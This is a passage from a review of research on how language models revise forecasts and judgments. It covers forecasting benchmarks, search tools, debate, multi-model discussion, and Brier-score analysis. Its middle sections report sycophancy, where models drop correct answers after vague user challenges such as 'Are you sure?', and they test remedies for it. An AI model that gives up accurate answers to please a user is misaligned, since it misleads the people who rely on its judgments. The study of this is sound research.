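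Research on people has covered the two parts of such a test only separately. Keysor and colleagues measured confidence in a plan before and after a premortem, but the plan had no real outcome. Buehler and colleagues recorded when students finished their assignments, but the students predicted only once. For models, the study of late-stage cancer trials comes close because it has both forecasts and outcomes for a real risk. A researcher could add a second pass to it with fairly little work.

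Reflection after the event is a poor substitute for a premortem. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches and reflect on each forecast once they had the score. After wrong picks, the missed factor the models listed most often was the underdog's defensive organization, which came up 62% of the time. The study didn't ask for the same explanation before kickoff, as a premortem would, so we don't know whether the models would have identified this factor or given it the right weight. The models also differed widely in how they graded their own errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled 86% of its wrong picks incorrect, while ChatGPT did so for only 36% and labeled most of the others partially correct.

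A test on rare clinical risks should also compare the expected number of cases with the actual number, in addition to scoring the forecasts. Suppose that 5% of patients have a complication and a model gives every patient a 5% risk. If a vivid premortem then doubles every estimate to 10%, the Brier score gets worse by only 0.0025, but a hospital that relied on the new estimates would prepare for twice as many complications as occur.

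### How well the strongest models forecast

By 2026, the best forecasting bots were close to the best human forecasters. In the Spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten top bots with those of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. For a question that resolves Yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

Metaculus reports that the bots averaged −1.25 against the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, and scored −2.51 on the 63 yes-or-no questions alone. On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, a score of −1.25 means that the professionals gave the eventual outcome a probability about 1% higher, in relative terms, than the bots did. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had scored −20.03, a difference of about 22%. Nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot.

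Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard version and one set to reason more before answering, and the version that reasoned more scored higher for all eight. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 4.6 points in the standard version and 11.3 in the other. All the pairs faced the same questions, so the results are not fully independent, but eight out of eight would be unlikely by chance.

Wang and colleagues tested newer models on 287 questions posed as of July 1, 2026, with and without tools to search for information published by that date. They reported accuracy on another scale, but it converts directly to Brier scores:

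| Model | Without tools | With search | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 | 0.036 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.176 | 0.037 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 | 0.021 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 | 0.053 |

Search improved each of these four models more than any model prompt in the first Schoenegger study improved on its control. The models that opened the most pages per question tended to improve the most, so the amount of reading seems to matter. On 54 questions that also had a price on Polymarket, the leading agents forecast about as well as the market. The World Cup results were similar, with the betting market scoring 0.469 and the best model 0.471 on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2.

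On 76 of the 287 questions, the models' average score was worse than the score of a constant 50% forecast, both with and without search. Search moved the average from worse than that baseline to better on 41 other questions and did the reverse on 11. In one of the failures that Wang and colleagues traced, published box-office forecasts had all overestimated a film's opening. The models found and followed those forecasts and treated the few dissenting views as unlikely extremes.

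## Revision under criticism and with new evidence

Sometimes a forecaster revises because a user objects or because new facts arrive. An objection may contain no facts, so a model that readily changes its answer when challenged can look open-minded while becoming less accurate.

### "Are you sure?"

Language models often agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2023, Laban and colleagues challenged models with questions such as "Are you sure?" and found that accuracy fell. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, describes the result as models frequently abandoning a correct answer after a brief challenge. The models of 2023 are obsolete, but some small models still gave up correct answers in Lee's *Room to Reconsider*, where the challenge also ends with "Are you sure?"

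A user's challenge can be evidence that an answer is wrong even when it includes no reasons. Bui applies Bayes' rule to the user's reply, as to any other evidence. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, and the user objects to 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio for an objection is 1/3, so after one the odds that the answer is right fall from 4 to 1.33, and the model should be 57% sure. If the user asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, the ratio is 1 and the model should stay at 80%.

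Bui tested how five Gemini models, from 3.5 Flash-Lite to 4.0 Argon, respond to a user complaint that names no fault. The models judged whether finished pieces of code met a list of requirements, then received the complaint. Their confidence fell by about the same amount whether or not the code met the requirement. Much like rescaling, the complaint lowered confidence without separating good judgments from bad ones. It also led the models to overturn 744 of 6,074 correct judgments, or 12.2%.

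### Writing down the claims before reading the criticism

Bui's remedy comes from the writer Annie Duke, who advises people to record what they believe, why, and how sure they are before they learn how a decision turned out. In response to a separate request, before it sees the user's reply, the model lists three to ten claims its work depends on. It gives each claim a probability and names the evidence, which might be a passing test or "none (guess)".

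The model then receives the reply, this record and a set of rules. It updates only the claims the reply concerns, and changes its work only where a claim's probability has dropped below 50%. If the reply doesn't identify a fault and all the claims are strong, the model asks the user what is wrong.

With the record, the models overturned only one of 6,130 correct judgments about code. The rules all but dictated this result, because none of the complaints named a fault. A second experiment was more demanding. Each model received 15 sound reports or calculations with mistaken criticism, and five flawed ones with a valid correction. The table pools the five models:

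| Condition | False reversals | Flawed drafts fixed | Drafts that passed afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 58 of 100 |
| Record written after reading the criticism | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 65 of 100 |
| Record written before, without probabilities | 32 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 66 of 100 |
| Record written before, with probabilities | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 89 of 100 |

The second and fourth conditions used the same request and the same rules, so most of the difference between them came from timing. According to Bui, this is because a model that has already read the objection writes a weaker record that agrees with it. The third condition is harder to interpret because, without probabilities, the model also needed a different rule for when to change its work.

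A record can also end up repeating the criticism it is supposed to guard against. In one long coding session, the model kept its work after a vague complaint, but in its next record it cited that complaint as evidence that the code needed revision. When the user complained again, the model rewrote the code, and the new version met only one of the six goals the original had met.

### Telling a model to stand firm

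It would be simpler to tell the model not to give in. Bui tried four such instructions of increasing strength on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. For each model, 238 hints wrongly challenged a correct answer and 238 pointed out a real mistake. The stronger the instruction, the more mistaken hints the models resisted, but they also rejected more of the valid ones. The table shows the average of two shares, mistaken hints resisted and valid hints accepted:

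| Model | No instruction | Strongest instruction to stand firm | Record before criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 56.9% | 61.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.1% | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 70.4% | 75.2% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.6% | 79.0% | 79.0% |

Standing firm was therefore better than doing nothing here, and the record improved on it by at most 2.4 points. The instruction did even better on the reports. In a separate run, 97 of 100 drafts passed with the strongest instruction and 94 with the full record.

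The instruction failed more clearly on unfinished work. When Gemini 3.5 Flash was still writing code, the instruction to stand firm unless the user gave new evidence led it to leave the code unchanged after 6 of 11 valid bug reports. With the record, it acted on all 11. But it also acted on every valid report with neither the instruction nor the record, and it completed 6 of the 17 tasks either way.

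The record has costs of its own. On SycEval, a set of open-ended questions with both helpful and misleading challenges, it roughly halved false reversals, but four of the five models became worse at balancing resistance and correction. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, false reversals fell from 9.4% to 5.4%, while the reported averages imply that successful corrections fell from about 64% to 46%. If both kinds of error cost the same and a share q of challenges are mistaken, the record helps only if

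q × (fall in false reversals) > (1 − q) × (fall in successful corrections)

With these figures, more than 82% of the challenges would have to be mistaken.

The damage was greatest on a set of financial calculations, where the smaller models' first answers were often wrong and over 70% of the replies contained useful hints. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 74% of these tasks without the record and 42% with the record, which had preserved guesses.

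That is a warning for forecasters, because part of any forecast is a guess. A record for the 80% forecast of UK growth might include the claim that growth of exactly 0.6% counts as a no, which the forecaster can check in the question. It might also include the claim that retail sales will hold up in June, for which there is no evidence yet. A bare "Are you sure?" is a reason to look again at the retail sales claim, and a report of weak June sales is a reason to lower its probability, but neither is a reason to doubt the claim about 0.6%.

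### Rechecking the weakest claim

Bui also tested a version without user feedback. In one prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, Bui asked the model to work out an answer, list two to four claims that all had to be true for the answer to be right, and give each a probability. The model then rechecked the least certain claim and changed its answer only if it found a definite error. It made this structured second pass within a single reply, although it received the instructions with the question.

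The model also had to calculate its confidence by multiplying the probabilities of its claims. For example, claims at 80%, 75% and 80% give 48%. If any claim was below 85%, the model could not report a confidence above 80%.

The table compares 500 answers from each model with those from a separate, ordinary run without these instructions. The Brier score applies to the model's stated confidence that its own answer is right. The last column shows the score the model would get by always stating a confidence equal to its accuracy in the ordinary run.

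| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 9.4% → 14.4% | 0.704 → 0.472 | 0.085 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% → 35.0% | 0.580 → 0.488 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.0% → 37.6% | 0.549 → 0.440 | 0.221 |
| Gemini 4.0 Argon | 45.6% → 46.6% | 0.438 → 0.344 | 0.248 |

The Brier scores improved a great deal, but this is weak evidence of informed revision. The models had been so overconfident that almost anything that lowered their confidence would have helped. Multiplying probabilities and capping the result lowers confidence whether or not the recheck finds anything. Even after revision, all four models scored far worse than a constant forecast.

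The gains in accuracy are more interesting, because rescaling can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. Accuracy rose in all four comparisons, though only the gain for Flash-Lite remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The prompt also asked for a thorough derivation before the recheck, and the ordinary answers came from another run, so we can't tell how many answers the recheck itself changed.

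A control on coding tasks suggests that much of the benefit doesn't depend on the list of claims. Gemini 4.0 Argon passed 16 of 30 tasks normally, 21 when it only reviewed its changes before submitting them, and 22 with the full procedure. On a set of shorter command-line tasks, the full procedure lowered the model's pass rate from 45.3% to 32.8%, a difference that could just about be due to chance.

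### Forecasts that change during research

An agent that searches between its first and second forecasts has more than its own reasoning to work with. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) follows two agents that researched each question in stages. After each stage, the agent recorded its current probabilities, the evidence and what to look for next, and the software then deleted the raw search results. The two agents started from the same model and differed in the method of reinforcement learning, called PPO for one and GRPO for the other. The table shows their Brier scores at the first and last records:

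| Questions | PPO agent | GRPO agent |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench (229) | 0.200 → 0.160 | 0.176 → 0.183 |
| FutureX, easiest level (53) | 0.153 → 0.133 | 0.121 → 0.116 |
| Polymarket (126) | 0.177 → 0.147 | 0.187 → 0.153 |

Five of the six scores improved. The PPO agent's improvement of 0.040 on ForecastBench is larger than that of any model prompt in the first study by Schoenegger and colleagues. Little of the agent's improvement came in the last quarter of the research.

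In one case, the question was whether Airbnb's stock would reach $188 in a given week. The PPO agent found a daily high of $189.33 and forecast 98%. It then learned that only prices after the market's creation counted and that the high might have come before then. It lowered its forecast to 58% and eventually to 45%. The stock did not reach $188 in the period that counted, so the revision improved the score from 0.96 to 0.20.

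The other question was whether anyone would say "leprechaun" in an episode of a television series. The GRPO agent began at 4% because the word is rare. After reading that a central character was half leprechaun, it raised its forecast to 94%, and someone did say the word.

In both cases, the new facts clearly justified a large change. But both agents also looked up the price on a prediction market, and the GRPO agent explicitly used it in its forecast. On the Polymarket questions, the market's prices at the deadline scored 0.134, better than either agent. An agent could therefore improve just by moving toward the price it found. That is a sensible use of evidence, but it doesn't show that the agent can weigh evidence itself.

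The size of the improvement also doesn't measure the value of evidence. The agents had usually done some searching before their first record, so 0.200 isn't the score of a forecast made without evidence. They also had more time to reason between records, and the study has no comparison with agents that kept revising without searching. Wang and colleagues measured the value of evidence more cleanly by comparing the same models with and without search.

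Access to evidence is also not enough by itself. The two agents had the same search tools and questions, but only one improved on ForecastBench.

### Debate and deliberation

Other people and models can supply both criticism and facts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested how debate affected the judgments of 507 people and several language models. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and chose again.

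| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was the decline for Gemma 3 4B. People who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the statements, did not improve.

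Because people started below 50%, a debate that left them confused and guessing would also have raised their score. Judging from the percentages, this group had about 92 people, too few for a score of 57.6% to rule out guessing. But when the researchers added the people who read a debate before a group discussion, 61.3% were correct afterward, which is hard to explain as guessing in a sample of around 200.

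The title is a little misleading, since most of the models were far more accurate than people before the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The people were not experts and had much to learn, while most of the facts were probably in the models' training data. The debate gave the models little besides a well-written argument for the false statement.

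*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) reports more encouraging results from having models discuss a question as equals. Each group consisted of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered alone. The three then exchanged messages of about seven words in a simulated chat room for up to ten rounds and tried to agree.

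The answers that three different models agreed on after discussion were more accurate than the average of their first answers. This held for estimates of how many disks were in a jar, ratings of conference papers, and forecasts of the 2026 World Cup made without search. On the jar task, showing the models each other's numbers without discussion also helped, but less. When the group was three copies of one model, discussion did not reliably improve on averaging for either the jars or the papers.

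On the World Cup questions, the discussing groups were more accurate than the averaged forecasts in 31 of 44 events. But the researchers scored every forecast as a probability for the betting market's favorite, and the favorites won 35 times. If the averaged forecasts gave favorites too low a probability, raising every probability would have improved the score even if the groups were no better at telling which favorites would win. The researchers didn't compare the groups with a recalibrated average, so some or all of the gain could come from rescaling.

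Discussion also wasn't the best option. Gemini alone beat the mixed group on the jars and the World Cup, and Claude alone beat it on the papers, but nobody could have known in advance which model to trust.

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since both found that discussion helped mixed groups of models but not copies of one model. Carro and colleagues also let models discuss their answers after a debate. In groups of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a difference that could be chance. In mixed groups of seven, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Scores were low because the researchers had told about half the models in each group to start from a false belief.

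Carro and colleagues' data on which models changed their answers suggest why. In groups of three copies of the same model, a copy outnumbered by the other two gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In mixed groups of three, an outnumbered model gave up a correct answer 18.7% of the time and a wrong one 25.8% of the time. The copies mostly followed the majority, whereas the correct answer had some advantage in mixed groups. The mixed groups also had different personas, so the benefit may not come entirely from using different models.

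Debate and discussion are still different tasks. A debate judge reads two assigned positions, one of them false by design, while members of a discussion start from their own answers. A model from another company is also likely to make different mistakes. A forecaster with access to several models will therefore probably gain more from asking a different one for its forecast and reasons than from asking the same one to argue with itself.

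### Whether a second pass needs new information

These results seem to support the argument by Tao and colleagues that a model's uncertainty can't fall when it sees only its own earlier answer. The argument is correct about p*, the best forecast that the available information allows. As shown at the start, the expected Brier score of an actual forecast f is (f − p*)² + p*(1 − p*). The second term depends only on what the forecaster knows, so reflection can't reduce it. The first term is the error from using that knowledge badly, and a second pass can reduce it without new facts.

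In the UK growth example, a base rate of 45% and strong figures for April gave a forecast of 71%. A forecaster who knew both facts but said 80% could gain (0.80 − 0.71)², or about 0.008, by using them properly. The second term is 0.71 × 0.29, or 0.206. If the figures for May have a 60% chance of raising the best forecast to 90% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 42.5%, seeing them would reduce the second term to 0.152 on average. That is a gain of 0.054, almost seven times the gain from better reasoning.

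Using existing knowledge can also improve a forecast more than new evidence does. If the forecaster also knew that growth tends to fall back after a strong quarter, the best forecast might have been 43%. Leaving that knowledge unused would then have made the forecast worse by 0.137, more than the May figures could improve it.

First answers can fail to use facts that the person or model already knows, as Kahneman's curriculum expert and Hills's demonstrations with ChatGPT-4o showed. Claude Haiku 4.5 also made its corrections on the logical formulas without new facts.

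The theory by Yang and colleagues also predicts how quickly repeated revision approaches its limit, U = r/(r + h). From a first-pass accuracy of a, accuracy after t rounds is

U − (1 − h − r)ᵗ(U − a)

In the earlier example, each round overturned 10% of correct answers (h) and repaired 40% of wrong ones (r). The distance to the 80% limit then halves each round, so a model that starts at 60% reaches 70%, then 75%, then 77.5%. Fresh answers would on average leave accuracy unchanged, so a rise like this means the second pass favors correct answers.

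Outside information changes the limit that accuracy approaches. If someone tells the model which answers are right, h is zero, and accuracy tends toward 100% as long as the model sometimes corrects a wrong one. With r still at 0.4, the model that started at 60% would reach 91% after three rounds, compared with 77.5% without that information.

Nothing can confirm a forecast before the event, but a record of the forecaster's reasons, written before the second pass, can help show whether that pass found anything new. If the reasons for moving from 80% to 70% were already in the record, the forecaster needs to explain why they now deserve more weight. If the second pass adds a relevant fact, such as how much growth usually falls after a strong quarter, the forecaster can look it up before deciding how much to change the forecast.
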